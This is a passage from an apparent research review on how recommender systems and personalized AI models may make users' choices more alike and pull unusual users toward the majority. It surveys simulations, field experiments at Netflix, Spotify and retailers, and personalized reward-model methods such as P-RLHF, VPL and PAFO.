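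Pairing users by their true tastes reversed part of the result. With the original pairing, every recommender in the same simulation made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. With pairs based on true tastes, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made users far more alike than the random one did.

Both results can describe the same failure. Suppose Ruth and a third user, Sam, both love courtroom dramas, while Ann likes musicals. The system has mistaken Ruth for someone like Ann. Each of the three watches four films.

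| Pair | Index with ideal recommender | Index with actual system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Sam, who have the same tastes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/7 = 0.14 | −0.46 |
| Ruth and Ann, whom the system treats as alike | 0/8 = 0 | 2/6 = 0.33 | +0.33 |

Ruth is watching musicals she doesn't much care for. A researcher who pairs her with Sam will report that the system makes users less alike than it should, while one who pairs her with Ann will report that it makes them more alike than it should.

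Pairing users by their true tastes tests whether people who want the same things end up with the same things, though a low figure may only mean that the recommender is inaccurate. Pairing them by the algorithm's own representation tests whether people the system treats as alike come to behave more alike than their tastes would justify. This is closer to the worry about Ruth, but it has two weaknesses. First, the pairs change whenever the system retrains and differ between algorithms, so comparing two algorithms also means comparing different pairs. Second, a system that infers similarity from past choices will tend to pair users whose choices already overlap, perhaps by chance, so some of the excess over the ideal could appear even if the recommendations affected no one.

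Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random. These pairs don't depend on the algorithm's estimate of who is similar or on a search for the closest match, so they give better evidence that the simulated population as a whole became more alike. Every recommender except the random one still raised overlap above the ideal. The popularity recommender raised it most, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering at about the same level, and content filtering raised it least.

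The same research group published its full replication in *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), as a case study for a simulation toolkit. They ran each recommender 400 times, while the original study averaged over ten runs. With the original pairing, they got qualitatively similar results, including a much larger effect when the systems retrained repeatedly. Their matrix factorization differed somewhat from the original, so the similar results are mildly reassuring about robustness.

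The replication was not fully independent. The original description left several details open, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance, and the replicators tried many versions before settling on the one that best matched the published results. They also couldn't tell whether the remaining differences were noise, because the original figures didn't show how much results varied between runs. Their published comparison uses the algorithm's own pairs, so it supports the original finding for those pairs but doesn't test the finding for random pairs.

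### What the Jaccard index misses

The index counts only identical items. Lucherini and colleagues describe two viewers, each loyal to a different creator. If both creators gradually move toward the same style, the viewers watch much more similar material, but they still share no videos and their index stays at 0.

Two users of an assistant will almost never receive the same answer, so a team would have to compare features of the answers instead, such as length, warmth or how often they disagree with the user. The team could average each feature for each user and measure the distance between users' averages.

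The index also depends on how many items each person has. If Ruth has watched four films and Ann 40, the index cannot exceed 0.1, however similar their tastes. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, everyone picks one item per step, so this problem doesn't arise. In real logs, a change in how much people use a service could be mistaken for a change in how alike they are.

Distances can also be misread. When Lucherini and colleagues extended the simulation to creators who adapt to their audience, they measured the distance between users' average choices. They report that this distance grew more than was needed to maximize users' utility, and they take this as a sign of homogenization, although on its face a larger distance means that users' choices were further apart. Whatever the explanation, a report should say in words which direction counts as "more alike".

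Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and related systems and found very little consistency in the measures the studies used. Studies of "filter bubbles" were especially hard to compare, because some followed a single user over time while others compared users with each other.

### More varied and more alike at the same time

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. This happens, for example, when everyone adds the same three bestsellers to their usual shopping.

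Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, took the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two further years of purchases, retraining the recommender every month. An *adoption rate* set the probability that a customer would pick from the 20 recommended products instead of choosing on her own. As they raised it from 0 to 1, the Gini coefficient of individual customers' purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, which means that customers spread their purchases more evenly. But for most recommenders, purchases across the whole population became more concentrated on popular products.

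Similarity between customers depended heavily on the algorithm. The average Jaccard index rose by up to 110% with LightGCN, which spreads information through a network linking customers to products, but fell by up to 33% with NeuMF, a neural network method related to matrix factorization. NeuMF was also the most accurate system tested, so at least in this setting, better predictions did not require customers to become more alike.

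Barlacchi and colleagues calculated the individual measure only over products the customer had already bought, so it reflects how evenly purchases are spread across those products, not how many different products the customer buys. A customer who buys from just two categories, five times each, has a coefficient of 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. A customer who buys once from each of nine categories and ten times from a tenth has a coefficient of 0.43, which counts as much less diverse.

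Their simulated customers also have no lasting tastes for particular products. When a customer chooses on her own, she picks from a list of generally popular products, products she has bought before and a few unfamiliar ones. She scores each one by its popularity, with a bonus for rare products and some random noise. So the simulation can show purchases converging, but not that anyone moved away from what she wanted.

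Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) reinterpreted the earlier result in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, a follow-up that simulated both Amazon purchases and music listening on Last.fm. After two years, higher adoption generally still went with more evenly spread individual choices, clearly for music but only mildly for retail. But when they held adoption constant and followed users over time, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop steadily erodes diversity.

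That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The simulation's adoption rates include zero, where no user ever follows a recommendation. If diversity falls there too, something other than recommendations can cause the decline. The rules for independent choice are a likely source, since they draw 40% of the options from the user's own history and another 40% from what is generally popular. Repeat purchases also accumulate, which can make a running count look less even. Every group's choices in this simulation became less evenly spread over the run, but individual choices were mostly more evenly spread with recommendations than with zero adoption at the same date. Only the comparison with zero adoption isolates the effect of recommendations.

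Similarity between users again varied with the setting. In the retail data, it more than doubled between zero and full adoption under three of the eight recommenders. In the music data, where users' histories overlapped much less to begin with, the largest increase was about 15%.

### Narrowing without a recommender

Users' choices can narrow even without recommendations. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who don't know how much they will like an item until they try it. Each user tries 20 of 200 items arranged in a circle, with similar items close together. When she tries an item, she also learns something about how much she will like the items near it.

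Suppose a user expects a value of 0 from every item, then tries one and likes it, giving it a value of 0.5. In the paper's example, she now expects 0.25 from the items next to it and 0.125 from one further away, so she stays nearby. If she dislikes the first item, at −0.5, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the distant item, which is a reason to move away. But she is also less uncertain about the neighbours, so she will still pick one of them if she dislikes risk strongly enough.

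The researchers compared having no recommendations with two other conditions: a recommender that told users how much people in general value each item, and an oracle that told each user exactly how much she would like every item. Without recommendations, each user's successive choices became more and more similar. Recommendations reduced this narrowing by giving people a reason to try something less like their earlier choices. They also led many people to the same items, so similarity between users was highest with the recommender and lowest without recommendations.

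Similarity under the oracle lay between the levels with no recommendations and with the recommender. Some of the increase over no recommendations was therefore good for users, who had been missing items that most people, including them, would enjoy. Users' tastes don't explain the increase beyond the oracle's level. A team that used only the no-recommendation baseline would count the whole increase as homogenization.

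The recommender in this simulation knows from the start what people in general like and never retrains on users' choices. Users become more alike because they receive the same information, so a rise in similarity is not by itself evidence of a feedback loop. The result also fits with Chaney and colleagues' better than it first appears. Winecoff and colleagues point out that Aridor and colleagues' main measure follows one user over time, and that when Aridor and colleagues compare users with the Jaccard index, they too find that recommendations make users more alike.

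### How averages hide unusual users

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, use two variances to separate the two effects. Their simulation places 1,000 users and a growing catalogue of items on a line, much like the one-dimensional model, with most users and items near the middle. *Inter-user diversity* is the variance of users' average choices. *Intra-user diversity* is the variance of each user's choices around their average, averaged over all users.

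For example, suppose Ruth chooses items at 1 and 3, and Ann chooses items at −1 and 1. Their averages are 2 and 0, so inter-user diversity is 1. Each user's choices have a variance of 1 around her own average, so intra-user diversity is also 1. If Ruth switches to Ann's two items, inter-user diversity drops to 0 while intra-user diversity stays at 1, which is homogenization without narrowing. If Ruth instead chooses two items at 2, her choices narrow but her average doesn't move closer to Ann's.

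Anwar and colleagues tested three recommenders based on past consumption. Compared with no recommendations, all three greatly reduced inter-user diversity and barely changed average intra-user diversity. Items near the middle of the range of tastes start out with more potential buyers, so more people choose them. The recommenders then promote those items further, even to people whose tastes are far from the middle.

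The average variety of users' choices barely changed, because opposite changes in two groups roughly cancelled out. Users with unusual tastes shifted a long way toward the middle, and their choices became more varied because they now included popular items as well as the ones they already liked. Users near the middle made less varied choices. A team that measured only the variety of unusual users' choices might have seen the result as an improvement.

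Anwar and colleagues define the strength of a filter bubble as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. By that measure, the three recommenders weakened filter bubbles, but almost entirely by making users more alike. A team should therefore report both diversities, not just their ratio.

Barlacchi and colleagues also broke down individual diversity in their 2025 simulation by how much customers buy. Almost all of the increase came from medium and heavy buyers, while diversity barely changed for the lightest 10%. The researchers think the recommenders had too little data on light buyers to recommend well. Shrinkage is also strongest for light buyers, so a team should check users with little data separately from users with unusual tastes, though some users will belong to both groups.

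### A procedure for a team's own simulation

To find out whether its system could create the loop, a team can build a simulation around the system's own update rule. The team should make the following choices before looking at any results.

1. Fix the baseline. An ideal recommender shows whether users become more alike than their tastes call for. A version without recommendations, or an assistant without personalization, shows what the feature changes. To isolate the loop itself, compare the system with a copy that retrains equally often on choices it did not influence. Compare the versions at the same point in time, since choices can narrow under all of them.

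2. State who is compared with whom. Random pairs show whether the population is converging. For Ruth's problem, the most direct test is to pair unusual users with typical ones according to the tastes the team gave them, and to keep those pairs for the whole run. Pairs chosen by the algorithm are still useful for finding people whom it wrongly treats as alike. If the team uses them, it should report how similar their true tastes are.

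3. Report similarity between users and variety within users together, along with how concentrated choices are across the catalogue. For an assistant, calculate all three from features of the answers. Measure what users were shown separately from what they chose, because a narrow set of options and a user's own narrow choices call for different fixes.

4. Report unusual users separately. If five users in 100 are unusual, only about 10% of all possible pairs join an unusual user to a typical one. If the overlap in those pairs rises by 0.2 and nothing else changes, the average over all pairs rises by just 0.02. Plot each user's shift toward the average against her starting distance from it, and do the same for her loss of utility.

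5. Vary the user model. Start with fixed tastes, so that any convergence must come from behaviour. Then let tastes drift, let users reject every option, let them give explicit instructions and let them leave. If the result appears only under one set of rules, the team has learned which assumption to test on real people.

6. Run the simulation many times with different random seeds and report the spread. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), an item's popularity varied widely from one run to the next under the same settings. Publish the code too, since a single line can reverse the conclusion.

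Language models offer one way to vary the user model. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model play up to 20,000 shoppers over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining. Each shopper had a written profile based on a real purchase history. The language model periodically revised the profile to reflect recent choices, but kept the original as an anchor to limit how far preferences could drift. They reported individual narrowing, similarity between users and concentration side by side. Compared with conventional recommenders, which score each item, those that generate an item's code piece by piece generally kept users' options broader and made users alike more slowly.

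Such shoppers are more flexible than a formula, but one language model plays all of them, so its biases could make them resemble each other before any recommender has influenced them. Yang and colleagues' shoppers must also pick one item from every list, so they can never turn down all the options and ask for something else, which is what would help Ruth most. A team that uses simulated users like these should first run them with random recommendations and check that shoppers with unusual profiles make unusual choices.

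## What recommenders did to the choices of real users

Some studies of real platforms have found that recommendations made users more alike, while others have found that they made users less alike. The result seems to depend largely on the comparison group. Personalized recommendations may make people more alike than they would be with no recommendations, but less alike than if everyone saw the same bestsellers.

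### Compared with a simpler recommender

The largest recent experiment found a small move away from convergence. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during that time, such as new model architectures and different weights on plays and thumbs-up ratings.

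The researchers, all Netflix employees, measured concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of every title's squared share. If three titles have 50%, 30% and 20% of plays, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is also the chance that two plays drawn at random are of the same title, so it roughly indicates how much viewers have in common. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

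Plays moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, so the change doesn't seem to have put people off.

Aridor and colleagues' explanation resembles shrinkage. When the system has too little data to tell whether a viewer would prefer something else, it recommends popular titles. Suppose 30 viewers in 100 would most enjoy a moderately popular thriller, and the system identifies 18 of them. It recommends the current hit to the other 12. If a better algorithm identifies 21 from the same data, it recommends the hit to only nine. Titles with tiny audiences produce too little data for a better algorithm to help much. The study grouped titles by popularity and did not group viewers by how unusual their tastes were, but someone who mostly wants obscure titles probably gained little.

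Larger differences between algorithms seem to have larger effects. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to two million Netflix users and calculated what they would watch under other recommenders. A popularity list would lower engagement by 12%, and matrix factorization, which Netflix relied on ten years earlier, would lower it by 4%. Both would also make consumption much less diverse. These figures are predictions, though the model's estimates of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with estimates from a randomized experiment.

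A Spotify experiment found that users became less alike while each one's choices narrowed. In 2019 the company put a shelf of ten podcasts on the home screens of 852,937 subscribers who had never played one. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports the results over two weeks. For about half the users, a model picked the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

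Holtz and colleagues found that personalization raised podcast streams per user by 29%. They measured the variety of each person's listening with *Shannon entropy*, which is 0 when all of it falls in one category and rises as it spreads over more categories. Entropy fell by about 11% among people who would have tried a podcast with or without personalization. Diversity between users, based on how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix, rose by 6%.

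The control group makes the second result less surprising. Its users saw the same ten podcasts as everyone else in their demographic group, which would have made their listening more alike. We can't tell from the experiment whether personalized lists made people more or less alike than no shelf would have. Spotify had users who never saw the shelf, but the analysis left them out.

### Compared with no recommendations

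*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports an experiment in which a large retailer randomly divided 1,138,238 visitors to its Canadian website over two weeks in 2013. Most were in a control group that saw no recommendations. About 12% saw a panel of products that buyers of the current item had also bought, and about 11% saw a similar panel based on what people had viewed.

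Both panels concentrated sales, but the purchase-based one had a stronger effect, raising the top subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6% and the top five's from 10% to 14.5%. Individual customers' purchases did not clearly narrow, and may have become slightly more varied.

Lee and Hosanagar explain this by looking at which subcategories had buyers in common. The leading subcategory shared at least one buyer with 43 others when there were no recommendations, and with 61 when customers saw the purchase-based panel. Customers were trying more kinds of products, but they tended to try the same ones. Sales of niche products also rose while their market share fell, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that people with rare tastes have stopped finding what they want.

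The evidence on individuals is limited, because only 16,774 visitors bought anything and most of them bought one item. Concentrated sales are also just indirect evidence that customers have become alike. In Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 simulation, a similar item-based algorithm concentrated purchases but slightly reduced the overlap between customers.

Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, directly measured how much users' music choices overlapped. They studied a free iTunes add-on that suggested songs by six artists similar to the one playing. They compared 858 people who installed it in March 2007 with 858 similar people who didn't install it until May or later, using the songs each group added to their libraries from January to April. Among users of the add-on, the share of pairs with at least one artist in common rose from 24% to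 46%. In the control group, it stayed at about 20%.

Part of this increase occurred because users of the add-on acquired 78% more songs than before, and people who acquire more music are more likely to have an artist in common. When the researchers held the number of songs constant by random sampling, the share rose from 24% to 35%. They attribute about 44% of the original effect to people choosing a more similar mix of artists.

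They also divided users into five clusters by musical taste. With volume held constant, people from different clusters became more alike compared with the control group, while people in the same cluster showed no significant change. Of these studies, this one comes closest to Ruth's problem because it shows convergence between people whose tastes were initially far apart. But it doesn't show whether they changed by similar amounts or whether people with uncommon tastes changed more.

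The iTunes study was not randomized, and people who had just decided to explore more music may have been more likely to install the add-on. Matching people on their past downloads can't rule this out. The analysis also excluded people who uninstalled the add-on. The suggestions depended mostly on the music's content, with only a 10% weight on data about users' behaviour, so changes in what users chose had little influence on later suggestions. Two people who played the same artist would have seen much the same six names, which could make their libraries overlap without any feedback loop.

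### Why the results differ

| Study | Compared with | Length | Between users | Within each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Older version of the recommender | 60 days | Plays slightly less concentrated | More titles watched |
| Holtz and colleagues | Popular podcasts in the same demographic group | Two weeks | Less alike | Narrower |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Two weeks | Purchases more concentrated | No clear change |
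| Hosanagar and colleagues | Similar people without the add-on | Two months before, two after | More alike | More artists |

The two studies with no-recommendation baselines found convergence or concentration, and the two that compared recommenders with each other found the reverse. Four studies are too few to attribute this difference in results to the baseline alone, because they also differ in other ways.

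One difference between these studies is the algorithm. The retailer's system recommended products that other customers had already bought or viewed, which favours popular ones. Spotify's model could use someone's music history to suggest a podcast that few similar listeners had heard of. The Netflix calculation by Zielnicki and colleagues changes only the recommender and keeps the users and catalogue the same. In Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 simulation, LightGCN produced the largest rise in similarity, and it ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items when users always followed its recommendations.

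How much recommenders increase similarity between users also depends on the catalogue. In their 2026 simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues ran the same recommenders on 1,448 retail items and 9,254 musical artists. Retail customers who branched out mostly moved to already popular items. In music, the top artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them, which helps explain why similarity rose so much less in music. How finely researchers divide the catalogue can also affect the result. Spotify had only 13 podcast categories, so two people who listened to different true-crime shows counted as having the same taste.

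Exposure was usually shorter and weaker in the field than in simulations. Spotify removed the shelf as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. Simulated users, such as those of Chaney and colleagues, choose from the recommender's list at every step, while a Netflix subscriber can search for something else or stop watching. Field studies also can't compare choices with users' true tastes, so when they find people becoming more alike, some of the change may come from people discovering things they really like.

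Finally, past recommendations may already have shaped the control group's choices and the data its recommender learns from. About 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations. If those recommendations had pulled unusual viewers toward the majority before the experiment, both groups would have started with that distortion, and comparing them would not detect it.

The one-dimensional model shows how misleading this could be. In the fixed-taste case, Ruth's taste is at 2, but her behaviour settles at 1.67. Suppose an experiment starts there and gives her an improved recommender that removes only 20% of her observed distance from the average instead of 30%. Her behaviour then settles at about 1.76. Researchers would correctly conclude that the new version moved unusual users away from the average, although the system would still be pulling her behaviour toward it. Pausing personalization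 would reveal the remaining distortion.

### Did the systems learn from the choices they changed?

Most of these studies tested whether recommendations affect choices, which is only part of the loop. Holtz and colleagues never updated the podcast lists during the experiment. The Netflix experiment compared bundles of improvements, so it can't isolate the effect of retraining the recommender on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced.

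The retailer did retrain its algorithms every three days, but it used data from the whole website. Customers who saw the purchase-based panel made only about an eighth of the purchases during the experiment, so most of the new data came from people the panel had not influenced. A stronger test would give each group its own copy of the model and train it only on that group's choices. It would also have to run longer. If Ruth's taste drifted as in the earlier example and the system retrained monthly, her distance from the average would shrink by about 6% in 60 days. An experiment with eight million users could probably detect that change, provided the researchers measured users' distance from the average.

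*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on a short-video platform that wanted users to go to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told users to get some rest. The campaign instead increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

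Luo and colleagues think the recommender's estimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos was too low. It rarely showed those users any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The researchers call this an *inaction zone*, where the data are too weak to change the recommendations. The campaign produced new data, and afterwards the system recommended more related content. Ruth's warm answers are an example of the same problem, and the campaign's effect suggests that temporarily showing people something different can correct it.

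The experiment is good evidence that a temporary change in exposure can have lasting effects on a platform that keeps learning. It is harder to tell whether the system learned a taste that users already had or one that the campaign created. The main outcome was time spent on the platform, not similarity between users. Celebrity videos are popular with many people, so correcting this error could have made users more alike.

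The field evidence on taste is mostly indirect. In the Spotify experiment, personalization lowered the variety of listening by 17.7% for podcasts people started from the home screen, and by 3.3% for those they found elsewhere in the app. The 3.3% drop is weak evidence that the home-screen recommendations also affected what people looked for themselves. It may partly reflect a different mix of listeners, because the comparison includes only people who listened outside the home screen, and personalization changed who they were. The effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended, which is evidence against a lasting change in taste after brief exposure, but we can't infer much from this about the effects of several years of recommendations.

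Hosanagar and colleagues say they measured what people acquired, not their underlying preferences. Zielnicki and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They compared the chance that a viewer watches a recommended title with the chance that an average viewer watches it without a recommendation. They estimate with a model that 51% of the difference comes from viewers' existing inclination to watch the title, 42% from the extra effect of recommending it to people who are especially responsive, and 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. A system that treated every play as pure evidence of taste would therefore misread much of its data.

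### What carries over to assistants

An assistant that falls back on warm bulleted lists is much like Netflix falling back on popular titles. If the parallel holds, better inference from the same data should first help people with moderately common preferences, and may do little for those with the rarest ones. But Netflix has a long record of what each subscriber watched, while an assistant may not have enough useful data to improve in this way, as Eldagla and colleagues' weak results for established users suggest.

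The lesson about baselines also applies to personalized assistants. A team that compares a personalized assistant with one that gives everyone the same style may find that personalization makes users less alike. That wouldn't show that Ruth gets what she wants, or that the assistant hadn't influenced her recorded choices.

The effect sizes don't carry over to personalized AI models, because they depend on how many people choose the same film, product or artist from a shared catalogue. Netflix and Spotify also record some choices they did not influence, such as what people find when they search for something that wasn't recommended. An AI service may have no such record if a user wants a terse answer but doesn't bother to ask for one.

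## Testing whether a personalized model pulls unusual users toward the majority

The loop starts when the model estimates Ruth's tastes as closer to the majority's than they are. A team can test for this error by comparing the model's predictions with choices she has already made, without waiting for anyone's behaviour to change. In simulations, several personalized models have done much worse on minority tastes than on common ones. With real users, researchers have struggled to show that the personal part of the model has any effect.

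### How the models borrow from other users

Some methods learn a vector, a list of numbers, for each user. In P-RLHF, by Li and colleagues, the language model processes a user's vector together with their question. Training uses each of the user's choices twice, once with their own vector and once with the generic vector given to new users, so the generic vector picks up what users have in common.

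Variational preference learning (VPL) instead infers the vector from her past choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes an encoder, a network that turns a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over possible vectors. Training penalizes distributions that differ from a standard bell curve centred on zero, which is another form of shrinkage. Group preference optimization (GPO) also infers a user's preferences from a few examples, using a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

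Other methods, like the reward features of Barreto and colleagues, combine a small set of shared scoring rules, called a low-rank basis, using separate weights for each user. In LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If the only rule rewards warmth, LoRe can't represent Ruth's dislike of it, because that would require a negative weight. When Eldagla and colleagues tested a single shared rule on artificial users with opposing tastes, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. With two rules, LoRe also reached 89%.

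A personalized model that learns too few shared patterns can miss a minority's preferences completely. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a version of this for recommenders whose majority and minority users like entirely different things. If the system keeps only enough patterns to fit the ratings within some tolerance, it may drop the minority's patterns altogether. All majority users then get their favourite item, while minority users get popular items they dislike.

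Eldagla and colleagues' own method, reward basis decomposition, separates the population's weights from each user's departure from them:

score for user u = e · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e is a pretrained reward model's numerical representation of the question and answer, V holds the shared rules, w̄ is the population's weights, and δ_u is the amount by which user u's weights differ. Fitting looks for values that make the recorded choices likely under the Bradley–Terry model while keeping this penalty small:

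λ_pop × ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²)

The second term shrinks each user's departures from the population's weights. Suppose the population's weights on warmth and length are 1 and 0.5, and Ruth's true departures are −1.6 and −0.9. Her weights should then be −0.6 and −0.4, so she dislikes both. If the penalty halves her departures, her weights become 0.2 and 0.05. The model's adjustments for Ruth are in the right direction, but it still predicts that she slightly prefers warm, long answers, as the majority does.

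### Minority users in simulation

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy depends on how common a user's preferences are. A user's *support rate* is the share of other users who would make the same choice as her, averaged over her comparisons. If Ruth is one of 100 users, and on average 40 of the other 99 agree with her, her support rate is about 40%.

The researchers simulated all 100 users using Personal-LLM, a benchmark in which ten existing reward models had scored eight answers to each question. Each user had her own weights on those ten models, and each comparison paired her highest-scoring answer with her lowest. The settings put nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model, so the 100 users had only about ten different tastes. The researchers defined the minority as the 15% of users with the lowest support rates. Each user had 20 comparisons for training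 and 20 for testing.

In a second dataset, DSP, 500 simulated users each preferred one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% preferred the academic style and 25% the business style. The other three styles had 5% each, and their users made up the minority.

| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
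| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO were less accurate for minority users than a model with no personalization. The minority figures come from only 300 test comparisons, so VPL's result, 19 fewer correct than the unpersonalized model, could be chance. GPO got 68 fewer correct, which is much harder to explain by chance.

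The unpersonalized model's gap between the two groups is less informative than it looks. A model that always predicts the majority's choice is right about a user exactly as often as she agrees with the majority, so it scores low on users with low support rates almost by definition. More informative measures are how much personalization raises that score and how much it could. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on minority users' data alone, and it predicted 86.7% of those users' choices correctly on Personal-LLM. These users were about as predictable as anyone else. P-RLHF raised the score from 56.7% to a little under halfway to 86.7%.

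Accuracy below 50% is better evidence of a pull, because a model with no information about a user's preferences should be right about half the time. Each DSP comparison pairs the user's favourite style with one of the other four, picked at random. A model that always ranked the academic style first and the business style second, with the rest tied, would be right 25% of the time for minority users. The unpersonalized model, VPL and GPO scored between 31% and 34%, so they seem to have mostly applied the majority's ranking to everyone.

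VPL may have produced this result because the model stopped using the personal vector. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this can happen when data are sparse and the rest of the network can predict most choices without the vector. VPL then collapses into a single reward model for everybody. To check for this, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user with the opposite taste, and looked at whether the vector changed. Its average flipped sign in a working model but did not change in a collapsed one. A team can run this check in an afternoon without new data.

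Averages over all users can easily hide these problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also used Personal-LLM with very diverse users. Its unpersonalized model was right 90.4% of the time overall, ahead of VPL (86.6%) and LoRe (89.0%) but behind the paper's own personalized method (95.3%). Users can't have disagreed much on most of the comparisons if an unpersonalized model scored that high.

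In some simulations, personalized models do give minority users what they want. Li and colleagues took the ten annotators with the most data in a set of summaries and made seven always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter. P-RLHF learned to write long summaries for the seven and empty ones, the shortest possible, for the three. Barreto and colleagues tested their reward features on 500 new simulated users, and accuracy hardly fell as the users' tastes became more mixed, provided the model had at least 32 features. When they adapted features learned without distinguishing between users, the model did no better than the average-opinion model. So a pull toward the majority isn't inevitable, at least for users with plenty of data and tastes that the model's features can express.

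### PAFO's remedy

PAFO uses a model trained on everyone's data as the majority's specialist. It trains that model further on each minority group's data to produce a specialist for that group. It then trains a single combined model, starting from one of the minority specialists. For each pair of answers in the training data, the combined model learns to match the difference between the scores the relevant group's specialist gives them, while still fitting the recorded choices. PAFO requires group labels only during training. Afterwards, the model uses the user's vector and a few of her past choices.

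PAFO builds on P-RLHF and raised minority accuracy by about five percentage points over it on both datasets, without lowering majority accuracy. PAFO's minority accuracy on Personal-LLM was still well below the minority specialist's 86.7%, but the specialist was unsuitable for serving all users because its majority accuracy was only 74.5%.

A much simpler method, which gives minority comparisons 10% to 30% more weight in training, did nearly as well on Personal-LLM, with only five fewer correct predictions out of 300. On DSP, however, the extra weight lowered the majority's accuracy by two points.

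Both datasets suit PAFO because their minority users resemble each other. If nobody else wants what Ruth wants, there is no group to train a specialist on. Zhao and colleagues also assume that preferences stay stable. In a running service, the team would have to sort users by their recorded choices. If the assistant has already shifted Ruth's choices, the sorting may put her in the majority.

### Real users and empty personal terms

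Eldagla and colleagues applied reward basis decomposition to two datasets in which real people chose between language models' answers. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who mostly discussed value-laden topics, and Community Alignment has 15,000 participants from five countries. The researchers used 1,029 people from PRISM and 200 from Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, setting every personal term to zero changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On both datasets, another user's weights predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own weights did.

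They then checked whether the method could find individual preferences. They created 60 artificial users who judged the same answers. On 37% of the comparisons, at least two users made opposite choices. Each user's own weights predicted 91% of that user's choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights for everyone. They also planted opposing preferences in two groups of PRISM users, which raised the method's accuracy from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per user. But even the weaker of the two planted preferences they report was strong, at half the size of the typical difference between two answers.

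One explanation for the result on real users is that they have few stable individual preferences of this kind. Two people may disagree about a pair of answers for the same passing reasons that make one person change her mind. Lee and colleagues' results on PRISM fit this fairly well. Their best personalized method got 61.8%, against 60.1% without personalization, and VPL and LoRe did no better than the unpersonalized model. But people clearly differ in stable ways on some questions. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey from their other answers. Using a person's own profile instead of somebody else's raised accuracy by 8.7 points. Opinions on religion or immigration may be steadier than preferences between two chatbot answers.

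Too little data is another possible explanation. It could explain the results on PRISM, where each person had about a tenth as many comparisons as in Community Alignment. It's less convincing for Community Alignment, where the median user had 225 comparisons and even the users with the most data gained nothing.

The method may also miss preferences that vary by topic, because it gives each user the same weights on every topic. Ruth might want blunt criticism of a business plan and a gentle answer about a medical result, and a single weight on warmth would average the two. The method also relies on one pretrained reward model's representation of the answers, which may not capture what she cares about.

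Whether the model pulls anyone toward the majority depends on which explanation is right. If users have no stable differences, the population's answer is the best available prediction for everyone, and no one loses by getting it. If users do differ but the method misses it, everyone still gets the population's answer, which serves people like Ruth worst. The accuracy figures would look the same in both cases.

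High accuracy can also come from a formatting error. LoRe's published code formatted each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore identify the chosen answer by its punctuation, and it reached about 98% accuracy. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. Testing the model with another user's weights would have exposed the problem, because the punctuation marked the chosen answer regardless of the user.

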